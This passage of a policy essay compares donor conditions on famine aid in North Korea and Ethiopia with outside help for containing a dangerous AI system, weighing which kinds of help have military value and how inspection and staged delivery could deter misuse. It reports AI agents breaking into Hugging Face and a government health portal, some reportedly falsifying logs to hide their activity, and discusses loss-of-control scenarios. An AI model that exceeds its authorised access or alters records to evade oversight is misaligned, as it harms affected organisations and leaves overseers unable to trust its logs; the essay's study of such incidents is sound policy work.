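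This consistency harmed the people who had been eating the food. By June 2006, according to Voice of America, WFP was feeding 1.2 million people, so about five million had lost its help in six months. Some may have received grain from the harvest or from China and South Korea instead, but WFP had so few monitors left that it had little chance of finding out. The cut also had no visible effect on the government's willingness to accept more monitors until the United States made a much larger offer two years later.

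### How the American programme ended

The 2008 agreement gave WFP its largest presence in North Korea up to then and opened counties that aid agencies had never entered, according to BBC News' *UN strikes food deal with N Korea*. But Congressional Research Service's *Assistance to North Korea* (2009) records that shipments to WFP stopped in December 2008 because the two governments disagreed about how to carry out the agreement. The American charities kept receiving food until March 2009, when North Korea closed their part of the programme and told five of them to leave by the end of the month.

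The United States had delivered nearly 170,000 tonnes, about a third of what it had promised. In December the United States had held back food over the terms, but in March North Korea turned away food that was still arriving. Donors had assumed that the government would put up with monitors to get the food, but its willingness had limits. Smith had already reported North Korean officials as saying that they accepted monitoring for the sake of food, but were less happy to accept food for the sake of monitoring.

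Manyin and Nikitin (2013) report in *Foreign Assistance to North Korea* that the United States gave the country more than $1.3 billion in aid from 1995 to early 2009 and virtually none after that. Washington could then no longer use food aid to influence monitoring, because a threat to stop the food could work only while North Korea was receiving or expecting it.

WFP obtained good terms again in 2011 without American food. In March it found that more than six million people needed help, and in May it began an emergency operation for 3.5 million of them. In *Food At Last for the Hidden Hungry* (2011), an article on the website Global Issues, a WFP spokesman said that staff could now follow the food through the port, warehouses and trucks to the schools, hospitals and orphanages that received it. If this worked as he described, it was a real improvement on the tracking of 1999. But he was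 speaking for the agency that had negotiated the terms, and even with good access to schools, WFP would not have reached the street children of Chongjin.

The agreement also could not guarantee that foreign staff would stay in the country. North Korea closed its borders in early 2020 to keep out Covid-19, and the last foreign UN workers left in March 2021. Four years later, North Korea had still not let them return.

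### The halt in Ethiopia in 2023

The American and UN halt in Ethiopia was much larger than any charity's withdrawal from North Korea. In the spring of 2023, officials found food aid on sale in markets in Tigray, which was recovering from a two-year war between the federal government and the Tigray People's Liberation Front. USAID and WFP stopped food deliveries to the region, and in June to the whole country, where about 20 million people needed food aid.

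USAID said its review had found a "widespread and coordinated" campaign to divert food, but did not publicly say who had run it. A donors' briefing obtained by journalists said that federal and regional government bodies appeared to have organised the scheme and that military units across the country had benefited. An inquiry by Tigray's interim administration blamed Eritrean forces and federal officials, but also some of Tigray's own. The Ethiopian government promised a joint investigation with the United States. Its spokesman, Legesse Tulu, said it was propaganda to suggest that the government was mainly responsible.

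The American halt lasted about seven months in Tigray and six in the rest of the country. WFP began trial distributions in Tigray at the end of July, using new digital lists of recipients. In October USAID resumed food aid for refugees from other countries after the government agreed to give up its role in storing, dispatching and distributing the food. In December USAID resumed food aid for everyone else under new controls, including tighter registration and satellite tracking of trucks.

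The government stopped handling refugees' food, a substantial concession unlike anything donors had obtained in 1985. Donors probably got more in 2023 because the main suppliers stopped aid together and asked for specific changes. But a government can agree to new rules more easily than it can change what its officials do. The United States also closed USAID in 2025, so the agency that had won these terms could no longer enforce them.

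A study by Tigray's health officials and Mekelle University, reported by the Associated Press in August 2023, attributed more than 1,300 deaths to hunger in the places it covered and found that monthly hunger deaths rose after aid stopped. In January 2024, Ethiopia's national ombudsman reported nearly 400 recent deaths from starvation in Tigray and the neighbouring region of Amhara. Neither count shows how many deaths the halt caused, because drought and war damage were also causing hunger and researchers could not visit every village. But it is hard to believe that stopping food aid for half a year caused no deaths in a region that depended on it.

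### When did stopping aid change a government's conduct?

The 2023 halt in Ethiopia is the best evidence that stopping aid can work, and the North Korean cases suggest why it often doesn't. MSF supplied too little of North Korea's aid for its departure to matter, and the donors who supplied most of it kept giving. By 2005, North Korea could rely on China and South Korea if WFP left. Ethiopia in 2023 had no comparable supplier that could replace American and UN food within a few months.

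The government also has to value the aid more than whatever the demand would make it give up. Oxfam wanted to test water, and USAID wanted officials out of the warehouses. Both got most of what they asked for, although Oxfam got it too late. MSF wanted free access to everyone in need, which would have let foreigners see children whose existence the government denied. North Korea gave up American food aid in 2009 when it no longer wanted the monitors who came with it.

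Even a halt that meets both conditions hurts the recipients before it hurts the officials responsible, because officials are usually the last to go without food. Donors can limit the harm by resuming aid in stages. In Ethiopia, refugees got their food back two months before everyone else because USAID did not wait for the whole system to change. USAID could have asked from the beginning for different people to handle the refugees' food, which might have spared them some of the four months they went without.

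## Which kinds of help in an AI emergency could be turned to military use?

Donors to Ethiopia and North Korea could withhold the next shipment, although hungry people suffered as a result. But much of what a government would need against a dangerous AI system is knowledge, which a helper cannot take back after sharing it.

*Containment assistance* means outside help to stop, isolate or investigate an AI system that is acting dangerously or without authorisation. It has no history comparable to famine relief's, so most of the risks described below are inferences from how each kind of help works and from what the two governments did with food.

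The American research institute RAND studied the most serious emergencies of this type in *Strengthening Emergency Preparedness and Response for AI Loss of Control Incidents* (Somani, Friedman and colleagues, 2025). The report defines loss of control as the failure of human oversight to constrain a general-purpose AI system acting on its own, with potentially catastrophic results. According to the report, firewalls and malware detection may not contain such a system, and containment may fail if the system gains control of significant resources before anyone notices. The report also identifies no clear threshold for when an incident should trigger an emergency response. Without one, a government could declare an emergency to get help it wanted for other reasons, or deny a real one to keep foreigners out.

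In *AI Loss of Control Incident Management*, Gruetzemacher (2026) separates cases where regaining control would be extremely costly from cases where it would be impossible. For the impossible cases, he recommends investing in advance to restrict what an AI system could attack. Emergency help is therefore useful mainly while people can still regain control, which puts helpers under pressure to act before they have agreed on terms for their help.

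### What help could the victims of the 2026 incidents have used?

In July 2026, nearly 700 AI agents built with OpenAI models broke into Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models, during a safety exercise. They reportedly tried to hide their activity by falsifying logs. Australia later said that an OpenAI agent had breached a government health data portal. In *US, China plan AI incident channel*, Voice of America cites both incidents as examples of what a US-China channel might have to handle.

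An organisation that AI agents have attacked may first need help finding out whose agents they are. The company that runs them may then be able to stop them. Outside investigators could also try to work out what the agents were trying to do, but they would probably need the company's records.

Falsified logs would also make it harder to check how a government had used its helpers' work. In North Korea, WFP relied on waybills that officials had filled in. After an AI incident, the AI system may have altered the records too, and a government that had misused the work could blame the system for any gaps.

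In the Australian case, an agent from a foreign company, OpenAI, had entered a government portal. Australia could study its own logs, but it probably needed OpenAI's logs to learn what the agent had done elsewhere. VOA does not describe any outside help to Hugging Face or Australia. Neither incident shows how a distrusted government would treat its helpers, because Hugging Face is a company and Australia is an American ally.

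### Seven kinds of help

A helper could send experts, lend forensic tools that reconstruct what an intruder did inside a network, warn of software flaws that the AI system might exploit, or provide computing power. If copies of the dangerous system were running on rented servers abroad, the company that owned the servers could cut them off. A helper could also give the recipient access to a stronger AI model than its own, to search for flaws or trace the intruder. It could also teach the recipient safety methods, such as how to test a model and limit what it can do.

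Answers marked with a dagger (†) in the table are inferences. The four unmarked answers are based on cases described later in the section.

| Kind of help | Does it have military value? | Can the recipient copy it? | Can the helper withdraw it? | Does it free the recipient's own resources? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Expert teams | High, if they know how to break into networks† | Partly, through joint work | The people can leave, but their lessons stay† | Yes, its own specialists† |
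| Forensic tools | Some† | Yes, if it receives the software† | Only if the helper runs them† | A little† |
| Warnings of software flaws | High, until owners install a fix | Yes† | No† | A little, by saving search time† |
| Compute | High | No, but it can keep what it made with it† | Yes, if the recipient rents it | Yes, potentially a great deal† |
| Cutting off hosted systems | Low, unless the recipient picks an opponent's system† | No† | Yes, by restoring service† | Very little† |
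| Access to a stronger model | High† | Partly, by training a model on its answers† | Yes, if the helper hosts it† | Yes† |
| Safety methods | Some, because armies want reliable systems† | Yes† | No† | Some research time† |

Warnings of software flaws are probably the easiest kind of help to misuse. A computer running the faulty software is open to anyone who knows about the flaw until its owner installs a fix, so a warning meant for defenders can also help attackers. Reuters reported in August 2025 that Microsoft had restricted some Chinese firms' early access to information about newly found flaws after suspicions that a leak had helped hackers attack its SharePoint software. Microsoft clearly thought the risk was serious enough to give some defenders less information.

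A recipient that runs its own hacking operations could use forensic tools to make those operations harder to detect, because a tool that finds traces of an intruder also reveals which traces the helper knows how to find.

Of the seven kinds of help, compute is the most like grain. Suppose a government has 10,000 AI chips, all working on a military project, and needs 2,000 of them for 30 days to analyse logs and run defensive software. Without help, the project would lose a fifth of its chips for that period. If a helper lends 2,000 chips, the project keeps all 10,000, and a monitor who inspects the borrowed chips will find them doing what the government promised. The loan gives the military project 1.44 million chip-hours it would otherwise have lost.

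As with North Korea's grain imports, the loan frees resources for military use only if the government would otherwise have met the need itself. If it would have protected its military project and left the investigation undone, the loan frees nothing and only adds to the containment effort. A helper would find it hard to tell which the government would have done.

Expert teams free up the recipient's specialists in the same way, and the recipient can also choose where the teams work first. Ethiopia's port authorities unloaded tanks while grain ships waited. A government could likewise have foreign experts repair military networks before hospital networks, and all their work would still count as containment.

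When a cloud company helps by cutting off hosted systems, the government receiving the help gets almost nothing it can keep. But the company may have to rely on that government to list the accounts the dangerous system is using. The government could add the accounts of an opposition party or a rival's army, much as officials in a famine can decide who eats by controlling the list of people who receive food.

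A stronger model that can find weaknesses in the recipient's networks can also find them in someone else's. The risk of giving access to such a model depends largely on where it runs. If the helper hosts it, the helper can read the recipient's questions and end the service at any time, but the recipient can still save the answers and use them to train its own model, a technique called distillation. If the helper hands over the model's weights, the numbers that determine how it behaves, the helper can't take them back.

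### What does the US–China channel cover?

The United States and China have agreed to alert each other to serious AI incidents, but they have not announced any arrangement to help each other contain one.

Scott Bessent, the US Treasury secretary, proposed an AI incident alert system to Chinese officials in Manhattan on 20 September 2026. The talks left out chip export controls (Stanciuc, *The US has proposed an AI incident alert system to China*, 2026). Five days later, at the end of a summit between Presidents Trump and Xi, the White House announced a "bilateral communication channel" for AI incidents. The two countries also set up a separate dialogue on the risks and benefits of AI (Khaleej Times, *US, China to set up 'communication channel' for AI incidents*, 2026) and agreed to speed up work on military crisis communications (ABC News, *China and the US agree*, 2026).

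The announcement of a US-China communication channel for AI incidents gave no start date and did not specify which incidents would justify using the channel or what information each side would share, according to a Greek news report, InfoCom's *ΗΠΑ και Κίνα συμφώνησαν σε κανάλι επικοινωνίας για περιστατικά ΤΝ* (2026).

Paul Triolo, a consultant on Chinese technology policy, told VOA he thought an AI agent gaining unauthorised access to websites in either country would be a likely trigger. Kyle Chan of the Brookings Institution, who also spoke to VOA, expected the two sides to focus on serious physical or economic harm, such as an accidental cyberattack that shuts down a hospital. Triolo's threshold would cover the Hugging Face breach, but Chan's might not. Triolo added that each government would first have to require its companies to report serious incidents.

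On 10 November Bessent said the two sides also expected to exchange best practices for testing advanced models before release, according to The Straits Times' *US and China should stay clear-eyed on AI cooperation and competition* (2026). That would extend their cooperation beyond alerts to safety methods. But Trump and Xi announced no major breakthrough when they met again in Shenzhen on 19 November, according to The Straits Times' *Xi embraces Trump as China’s best option to contain chip row*. Chinese state media said Xi had called for more communication and coordination on AI safety risks.

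Bessent announced that the two presidents had agreed that humans should always be involved in military decisions that use AI, according to AsiaOne's *Trump, Xi agreed that military AI decisions should involve humans, Bessent says* (2026). His wording varied between "any military decisions" and "major military actions", which are very different commitments. Either version would let an army use borrowed compute or copied forensic tools, as long as a person gave the orders.

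Three days before the Shenzhen meeting, the US Commerce Department restricted China's access to advanced chips, including chips that Chinese organisations rent in overseas data centres. Global Times' *Xi meets Trump, calling for continued efforts to steer China-US relations* (2026) reports that China's foreign and commerce ministries objected. The rules show that the US government considers compute strategically valuable and that a government can cut off rented compute by regulation. An American company would probably need its government's permission to lend compute to a Chinese laboratory in an emergency.

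### Should rivals share safety technology?

Nuclear weapons provide the closest precedent. An unauthorised nuclear explosion could start a war, so even enemies have reason to help each other prevent one. In *Keep your enemies safer*, Ding (2024) asks why the United States shared safety and security technology with some nuclear states and not others.

Ding compares four cases. The United States shared basic technology with the Soviet Union in 1961–63, at the height of the Cold War. It withheld more complex technology from China in the 1990s and from Pakistan in 2000–07, but shared complex technology with Russia from 1994 to 2007. He attributes the difference largely to the technology. A state can describe a simple device to a rival without revealing much about its own weapons. Complex systems also depend on tacit knowledge, the practical skill that people learn by working together. Scientists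 can pass this on safely only if they have already built enough trust to know what to discuss and what to keep to themselves.

The argument is plausible, but four cases aren't enough to distinguish the effect of complexity from that of politics. Russia in the 1990s was weak and seeking Western help, while relations with China worsened at the end of that decade as the United States accused China of nuclear espionage. The United States might then have withheld even simple technology from China.

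Applied to AI, Ding's argument supports early contact between experts. A short document can explain a rule for reporting incidents, but teaching a foreign team to investigate an AI system that may be deceiving them would take much longer, and scientists who first met during an emergency would not know what they could safely say. Kelly, Mishra and Murphy (2026) similarly argue in *Before the first AI crisis* that Washington and Beijing should get into the habit of talking before anything goes wrong.

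RAND's *How Might the United States Engage with China on AI Security* (2025) discusses the permissive action link, a lock that stops anyone without the right code from setting off a nuclear weapon. The United States cooperated with the Soviet Union on this technology because a safer Soviet arsenal also made Americans safer. RAND accepts this precedent but warns that help with AI safety might also make Chinese AI more capable. It suggests that the safer option may be to avoid technical matters and talk about risk management and incident reporting.

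The worry that help with AI safety could add to military capability is reasonable, because a method that keeps an AI agent within its instructions also makes the agent more useful to anyone who wants to give it orders, including an army. Safety and usefulness overlap less in nuclear locks. A lock does not make a bomb more powerful, though it may make a government more willing to keep bombs ready for use.

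But RAND also says that later cooperation may depend on experts engaging with each other now, which is hard to reconcile with keeping technical subjects off the agenda. Talks about incident reporting might build some trust between officials, but they would give scientists little practice working together. If Ding is right, governments that followed the cautious advice would be ready to warn each other about an emergency but poorly prepared to help.

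A third group of researchers gives different answers for different areas of AI safety. In *In Which Areas of Technical AI Safety Could Geopolitical Rivals Cooperate?*, Bucknall and colleagues (2025) assess four areas of research for risks such as advancing dangerous capabilities and exposing sensitive information. They consider shared protocols and verification mechanisms (ways to check that parties are keeping an agreement) suitable for cooperation. Testing whether a model can help people make biological or nuclear weapons is riskier, because the tests may contain national security information.

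This distinction is more useful for planning than a general argument for or against sharing. It suggests that Bessent's proposed exchange on testing could be fairly safe if it covered when and how to test, but much less safe if it covered the questions in a weapons test. But Bucknall and colleagues were assessing planned research. In an emergency, helpers might have to share tools and data before anyone had time to separate the safe material from the dangerous.

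### Where the comparison with famine relief fails

Food gets eaten, so a government that diverts it to a militia soon needs more. That gave donors some power over later deliveries, and WFP's "no access, no food" rule depended on it. But a government that has learned a safety method keeps that knowledge, so a helper who discovers that it is misusing the method has nothing to cut off. A threat to stop helping would work much better with rented compute or a hosted model. Even with knowledge, a donor can sometimes make misuse pointless without controlling the recipient. For example, a warning about a software flaw is of little use to an attacker once everyone has installed the fix.

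The recipient may also be as technically capable as the helper. Ethiopia and North Korea could not quickly replace food aid with their own food, but China has been preparing for AI emergencies itself. According to *Emergency Response Measures for Catastrophic AI Risk* (2025), China classifies AI security incidents alongside natural disasters, and in September 2025 a Chinese standards committee issued a guide to emergency response for generative AI services. A government with its own experts needs less help, so it has less reason to accept conditions. It would also gain less from copying the helper's methods if it already has them.

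The nuclear comparison is also weaker because the United States has a smaller lead over China in AI than it had in nuclear science. Hecker (2026), in *A Personal Perspective of U.S.-China Nuclear Science and Security Cooperation*, describes China as a latecomer eager to learn from a country that led in every part of the field. Chris McGuire, a former US National Security Council official whom VOA quotes, says the United States is ahead in AI but China is close enough to believe it can catch up. American officials may therefore worry that even a small leak could end their lead.

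Governments supplied most of the food in both famines, usually through charities and the UN. In an AI emergency, the most useful helper may be a company, because companies run the models and own many of the servers. A company can shut down a hosted system within minutes and without a treaty. But it may worry about losing customers, and its home government may forbid it to help. Its own systems may also have caused the emergency, as OpenAI's agents did at Hugging Face. The company may then want to limit what outsiders learn about its mistakes, whereas donors who sent wheat to Korem had no reason to hide how the famine began.

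Finally, a government has more to fear from helpers in an AI emergency than from those who bring food. Food monitors in North Korea wanted to see kindergartens and warehouses, and the government still treated them as a security threat. AI investigators might need a laboratory's unpublished models or a map of a government network. *Infinite Potential* (Smith, Boudreaux and colleagues, 2025) describes an exercise, run four times, in which participants played senior American officials responding to an AI crisis. In the scenario, according to RAND, the AI controlled robots, drones, and water and power systems. Anyone who helped a country regain control of its power grid in such a crisis would also learn how to shut the grid down.

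A government with nothing to hide from an AI investigation might still refuse to admit the investigators because it doesn't want a rival's engineers inside its networks. Its refusal would therefore be weaker evidence of diversion than North Korea's refusal to name the kindergartens it was feeding. The helper could also misuse the operation by passing what its experts saw to its own intelligence services. Donors in Ethiopia and North Korea worried about what the recipient would do with their aid, but in an AI emergency the recipient would also have reason to worry about the helper.

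## What terms could keep AI emergency help from being captured?

The two famines suggest six safeguards for helpers in an AI emergency. Helpers could run a service themselves instead of handing over an asset, agree on access before delivering anything and then deliver in stages, and let inspectors choose what to check. They could also keep a second way to help that does not depend on the recipient government, hold every helper to the same terms, and share inspectors' findings with all of them. Nobody appears to have tested this combination in an AI emergency, so how it would work there is mostly inference.

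### When does misuse stop paying?

A government that is tempted to misuse help stands to gain something, *G*. It also runs a risk, *p*, that the helpers will find out, and if they do, it loses *L*. On average misuse costs it *p* times *L*, so misuse does not pay if:

*pL* > *G*

This assumes that the government keeps what it gained even when it is caught, and that it cares about the average result. A government that thinks it is about to lose a war may take the gamble anyway.

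WFP fell far short of this condition in North Korea in 1998. It knew at once when the authorities shut its monitors out of counties that had just received food, so it was certain to detect the broken promise. But the government lost only the fuel subsidy, worth about 2 percent of the food's value. That loss would have outweighed the gain only if the government had diverted less than about 350 of the 14,738 tonnes, and nobody knows whether it diverted any. To deter diversion of the whole amount, WFP would have had to cut later deliveries by more than 14,738 tonnes, or by more than 29,500 if it had only a 50 percent chance of noticing.

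The same condition applies to a loan of compute. In an example with invented numbers, a helper lends 2,000 chips in three ten-day stages and inspects at the end of each. The recipient values each stage at $3 million. Secretly diverting some of the chips to a weapons project would be worth another $1.5 million per stage to the recipient. If inspectors catch the diversion, the helper cancels the remaining stages.

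| Invented case | Gain | Loss if caught | Chance of detection needed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Misuse in stage 1 | $1.5 million | $6 million | Above 25% |
| Misuse in stage 2 | $1.5 million | $3 million | Above 50% |
| Misuse in stage 3 | $1.5 million | Nothing | No chance is high enough |
| Misuse throughout a single 30-day loan, inspected only at the end | $4.5 million | Nothing | No chance is high enough |
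| Misuse in stage 3, when another helper would also cancel a $9 million loan | $1.5 million | $9 million | Above 17% |

Even perfect inspection does not deter misuse if the helper has nothing left to withhold. Delivering help in stages deters misuse because the helper can withhold the next stage, but once the last stage is delivered, the recipient has to fear losing something else.

### Running a service instead of handing over an asset

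In Ethiopia in 2023, USAID resumed food aid for refugees only after the government gave up handling it. A helper in an AI emergency could keep control of its aid from the start by hosting a strong model on its own servers, running the forensic software itself and renting out compute by the hour. The recipient would hold only the results, so it would have less to gain from misuse.

*Options and Motivations for International AI Benefit Sharing* (Dennis, Manning et al., 2025), a report from the Centre for the Governance of AI, considers how to share AI's benefits with poorer countries. It isn't about emergencies, but its account of compute applies to them. It notes that a provider can adjust or withdraw access to cloud computing as needed, which is much harder with donated chips. It also distinguishes two ways of renting out compute. Infrastructure as a service gives the customer direct, virtual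 access to the hardware, while platform as a service gives the customer tools that the provider has already set up. In an emergency, a helper could offer a platform built only for reading logs and scanning networks, which would be harder to use for weapons research than direct access to the hardware.

A government that accepts these terms gives foreigners control over part of its defence when it is most vulnerable. *Reducing global imbalances in AI* (2026), from T7, a group of think tanks that advises the G7 countries, warns that a few providers can restrict or withdraw access, and that a disaster or war could interrupt it. Officials may also have to disconnect their networks to contain the AI system, and they could not then use a service that runs abroad.

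The fear of losing help over an unrelated dispute is realistic. Manyin and Nikitin describe a deal that would have given North Korea large-scale food aid in return for nuclear and missile concessions. The deal collapsed in April 2012, after North Korea launched a long-range rocket.

T7 recommends binding access rights and clauses that guarantee continuity. But a helper that promised never to withdraw would give up its means of deterring misuse. It could instead promise to withdraw only if inspectors found certain kinds of misuse, and not because of a rocket launch or a trade dispute.

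### Agreeing on access first and delivering in stages

The North Korean counties that closed in 1998 did so after the trucks had unloaded. A helper could avoid this by putting inspectors in the data centre, with working access to its records, before switching on any of the borrowed chips. The helper would release more chips only after the inspectors had finished their checks.

North Korea sometimes agreed to intrusive access before it received aid. GAO records that in April 1999, after the country accepted American inspection of a suspected underground nuclear site, the two governments and a group of American charities agreed on a project that included 100,000 tonnes of food. Officially, the United States did not link food to its security goals, though the timing suggests a connection. The inspection covered one site, and access to one site is much easier to define than access to every place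 that might receive food.

An AI emergency may not leave time to give help in stages. If the system is copying itself, help on the first day may matter more than all the help that follows, and a helper that held most of it back would endanger itself. The recipient would know this and might not believe a threat to stop helping, just as Mengistu had little reason to think that Reagan would let Ethiopians starve.

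The recipient also has to believe the helper's promises. *Sharing the AI Windfall*, an essay on how the United States might share the gains from advanced AI, names credibility as a key challenge for agreements to do so. A government that doubts the second stage of help will come has less reason to behave well during the first. Staged help is therefore better suited to weeks of investigation and repair than to the first few hours of an emergency.

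### Letting inspectors choose what to check

In North Korea, officials chose which kindergartens WFP's monitors saw, so WFP learned less from hundreds of visits a month than it would have from a smaller random sample. AI inspectors would need to choose for themselves which servers, accounts and hours of activity to examine, and give little notice. Software could help them check thousands of randomly chosen computing jobs.

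American lawmakers have not clearly secured random checks even for exported chips. The Chip Security Act, a bill against smuggling AI chips to China, lists on-site audits as one of several acceptable safeguards. Rehman (2026), in *Basic Problems With the Chip Security Act*, points out that the text a House committee passed calls for "periodic" audits, which need not be random. An owner who knew the date could move the chips beforehand. Rehman acknowledges having no legal experience, but the concern is worth taking seriously given what happened in North Korea.

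Few governments would let a rival's engineers inspect any server they chose, especially on military networks, where misused help would most likely end up. The two sides could agree in advance on a list of sites that are closed to inspectors and would get no help, as WFP did with closed counties. Random inspection would then protect compute better than it protects knowledge, because the agreement would keep borrowed chips out of military laboratories, but officials could still copy a list of software flaws from an open site to a closed one.

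### Keeping a second channel that works

In 1985 the United States threatened to supply northern Ethiopia from Sudan, but it had neither the trucks nor a charity willing to run the larger programme. In an AI emergency, a second channel would be any way of limiting the danger without the government's cooperation. Cloud companies abroad could cut off copies of the AI system on their servers. Software makers could send fixes directly to the owners of vulnerable machines, and specialists could protect hospitals and power companies in neighbouring countries.

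Helpers would have to arrange the contracts, staff and legal permission before the emergency. They could then partly protect themselves whatever the recipient did, which would make a threat to withhold other help more believable.

But if the system runs on the government's own servers, outsiders may have no second channel, just as agencies in North Korea had no rebel-held territory to work from. Breaking into those servers would be a cyberattack, and the government might retaliate. So a second channel could often slow the system's spread but not stop it at the source.

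### Binding every helper to the same terms

At one point in the 2000s, according to Manyin and Nikitin, the United States offered North Korea a basic amount of food, with more if it allowed better access and monitoring. The offer was worth less to North Korea because it could get food from China and South Korea without those conditions. A government that lost its borrowed compute could likewise turn to another supplier, unless all the suppliers had agreed not to replace what any one of them withdrew.

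The United States now applies one set of terms to many suppliers of compute, though for a different purpose. In November 2026, BIS, the Commerce Department's export control agency, issued a rule on chips that Chinese companies rent abroad (BIS, 2026). According to National Law Review's *BIS Targets Remote Access to Advanced Computing* (2026), exporters need a licence to send advanced chips to a data centre anywhere in the world if they know it will give a Chinese company more than a set amount of computing power. The Vanguard USA's *BIS Rule Targets Remote Access to US AI Chips Abroad* (2026) puts the limit at about 750 of Nvidia's H100 or H200 chips.

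If the 2,000 chips in the invented loan were of that type, they would be well over the limit. The rule also covers chips already installed in a foreign data centre, if the centre later starts using them in this way. Anyone who might lend compute to a Chinese company in an emergency would therefore be wise to arrange the licence beforehand. The rule cannot stop a supplier that uses only Chinese technology from offering easier terms.

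Rivals also have a reason to undercut each other, because the country that offers easier terms may gain influence over the recipient. If all the helpers stop because of the same mistaken finding, the people who depend on them have no other source of help. Even when the finding is right, a joint halt hurts the people who need the help, as it did in Ethiopia in 2023. Helpers might find it easier to agree on a short list of minimum terms, such as access for inspectors and no use on military networks, than on a complete contract.

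### Sending findings to every helper

Helpers can't enforce common terms if they don't know when the recipient has broken them. The UN's emergency coordinator in Ethiopia did not publicise his monitor's report on the militias. He had a reason to keep quiet, because his operation needed the government's cooperation. AI inspectors could avoid this problem by sending their findings to every helper at the same time, instead of through a coordinator.

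Aid agencies in North Korea shared some of what they knew. GAO reports that WFP, other UN agencies and dozens of charities met in Beijing in May 1999 and concluded that North Korea's government had not accepted international standards for making sure aid reached people in need. GAO also recommended that the United States ask WFP for regular reports on the restrictions its monitors faced and on where the food went.

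*Which Information should the UK and US AISI share* (2025) similarly argues that AI safety institutes, government bodies that study and test AI systems, could avoid duplicated work and build trust by sharing evaluation results and methods with partner institutes. Sharing is riskier in an emergency, because a finding might describe an unfixed software flaw or the layout of a power network, and any recipient could leak it.

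Inspectors could reduce this risk by telling every helper whether the recipient had kept the terms and where it had refused access, while giving technical details only to those who had to act on them. But the recipient might still let inspectors see less if it knew that one bad finding could lead every helper to withdraw at once.

### What can helpers already control?

Companies can already close the account of a customer who rents compute or uses a hosted model. Governments' legal power to make them do so is less settled. According to WilmerHale's *US Government Restricts Remote Access To Advanced AI Chips* (2026), the US Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) had previously advised that its export rules did not cover the service of providing computing power. BIS had also supported a bill to give it this authority, which may encourage companies to challenge the new rule on remote access in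 court.

Closing an account also works only if the company knows who is using it. *November 2026 US Tech Policy Roundup* (Lau, Frame and colleagues, 2026) describes allegations that Megaspeed, a Singapore data centre company and major Nvidia customer, helped provide restricted chips to China. A government that had lost its access could try to regain it through a similar intermediary.

Nvidia can also check where some of its chips are. Its Fleet Intelligence software uses data from the servers and the delay in their communications, according to EconoTimes' *Nvidia Requires Emerging Overseas Cloud Providers to Track GPU Locations* (2026). A signal in optical fibre travels about 200 km in a millisecond, so if it reaches a chip and returns within 10 milliseconds, the chip can't be more than about 1,000 km away.

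Nvidia now requires foreign "neoclouds", newer cloud companies that specialise in AI chips, to install the software. IANS's *Nvidia tightens checks on overseas AI chips* reports that BIS will be able to use the results in audits. TechRadar's *Buying Nvidia GPUs overseas now comes with new strict guidelines attached* reports that the system covers more than 100,000 chips, but that Nvidia had not announced any penalties for breaking the rules. Better detection does little to deter customers who don't expect to lose anything by breaking them.

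Congress had not made such checks compulsory by the start of December 2026. The version of the Chip Security Act that the House committee passed 42–0 did not force companies to build in location tracking or a remote off switch, according to ZDNet Korea's *칩 보안법, 美하원 외교위 통과...엔비디아·AMD에 '밀수방지' 의무화* (2026). The American chip industry's trade group had called the bill's tracking requirements "new, untested, and potentially infeasible". But Representative Bill Foster, a cosponsor, said Nvidia's staff had told him privately that they could do it, according to Newsroom America's *Nvidia Privately Told Lawmaker Chip Tracking Is Feasible, Despite Industry Group's Doubts* (2026). They put nothing in writing, and Nvidia did not confirm his account. Foster also planned a bill that would require a licence to operate advanced chips, with a system to verify the licence before each chip could connect.

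Checking what a chip is doing is much harder than checking where it is. *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (2025), a draft treaty, would have operators declare what their chips are running. It also suggests limiting the chips' speed or numerical precision, and cites the round-the-clock surveillance that UN nuclear inspectors use.

Researchers have trained software to recognise types of computing work from a chip's activity, but according to *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* (2025), they did not test it against anyone trying to deceive it. A state could slow the training of a new model so that it looked like ordinary use of an existing one. In one example this would double the training time, which a determined government might accept. Inspectors would also need to confirm that the chips were running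 the declared code.

Most of this work aims to distinguish training a model from using it, but a helper in an emergency would often need to know whose network the recipient was scanning. The chip's activity could look almost identical whether the recipient was searching for flaws in a hospital's network or a rival army's, so even a perfect activity monitor might miss the misuse.

Outside evaluators based in a laboratory could learn more, because they could read the instructions staff gave the system and ask what the results were for. But a government that admits foreigners during a security crisis is agreeing to much more than a company that lets evaluators test its model before release. Evaluators would also depend on their hosts for access and records, as WFP's monitors did.

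### What strict terms cost

Negotiating terms takes time. Helpers in an AI emergency would move much faster than the American officials who held up food for Meqele, but even a few days could be too long. They could write the terms in advance, as WFP did with the standard wording in its agreements. But North Korea signed that wording and then broke it, so preparing terms doesn't ensure that anyone will keep to them.

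Strict terms can also lead a government to refuse help, as North Korea did in 2009. A government that refused help with an AI system might harm its own people and put other countries at risk.

A government that expects intrusive inspection also has a reason to report an incident late. Suppose officials see a 5 percent chance of a disaster that would cost them $1 billion, and outside help would certainly prevent it. The help is then worth $50 million to them. If they think inspectors would learn secrets worth $200 million, they will keep quiet until the chance of disaster rises above 20 percent. By then the AI system may have spread too far for the help to work.

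Helpers could weaken this incentive by not requiring an inspection when a government first gives a warning, and setting terms only for larger help later. A government could then report a suspicious event without opening its laboratories. But helpers would have to judge the danger from whatever the government chose to tell them.

### Helping first and checking afterwards

When American officials delayed food for Meqele, the harm fell on hungry Ethiopians. If a dangerous AI system can cross borders, a country that delays help until its terms are accepted also puts its own hospitals and banks at risk. It should help before terms are agreed if it expects waiting to cause more harm than the terms would prevent. Terms prevent only some misuse, which weakens the case for waiting.

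Helpers could give aid in stages, starting by cutting off copies on their own servers, sending software fixes to everyone, and offering hosted services and short loans of compute. They have more reason to withhold a model's weights or instruction in how to break into networks, because they could not take either back.

Checking afterwards works only if the evidence survives. When North Korea closed counties to WFP's monitors, WFP had no independent record to rely on. A helper that runs a service on its own machines can keep a full record from the start. An expert team inside the recipient's network would need to send copies of its records abroad as it worked, in case officials or the AI system altered the originals.

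Once the danger has passed, the recipient government may no longer need its helpers and may refuse the inspection it promised. Helpers would then need to be able to take away something else the government wanted to keep. Dennis and colleagues suggest that countries could tie access to AI's benefits to compliance with safety rules. If helpers made the later inspection one of those rules, a government that refused it could lose access to compute and models that its hospitals and businesses used every day. That loss would again punish people who had no say in the decision.
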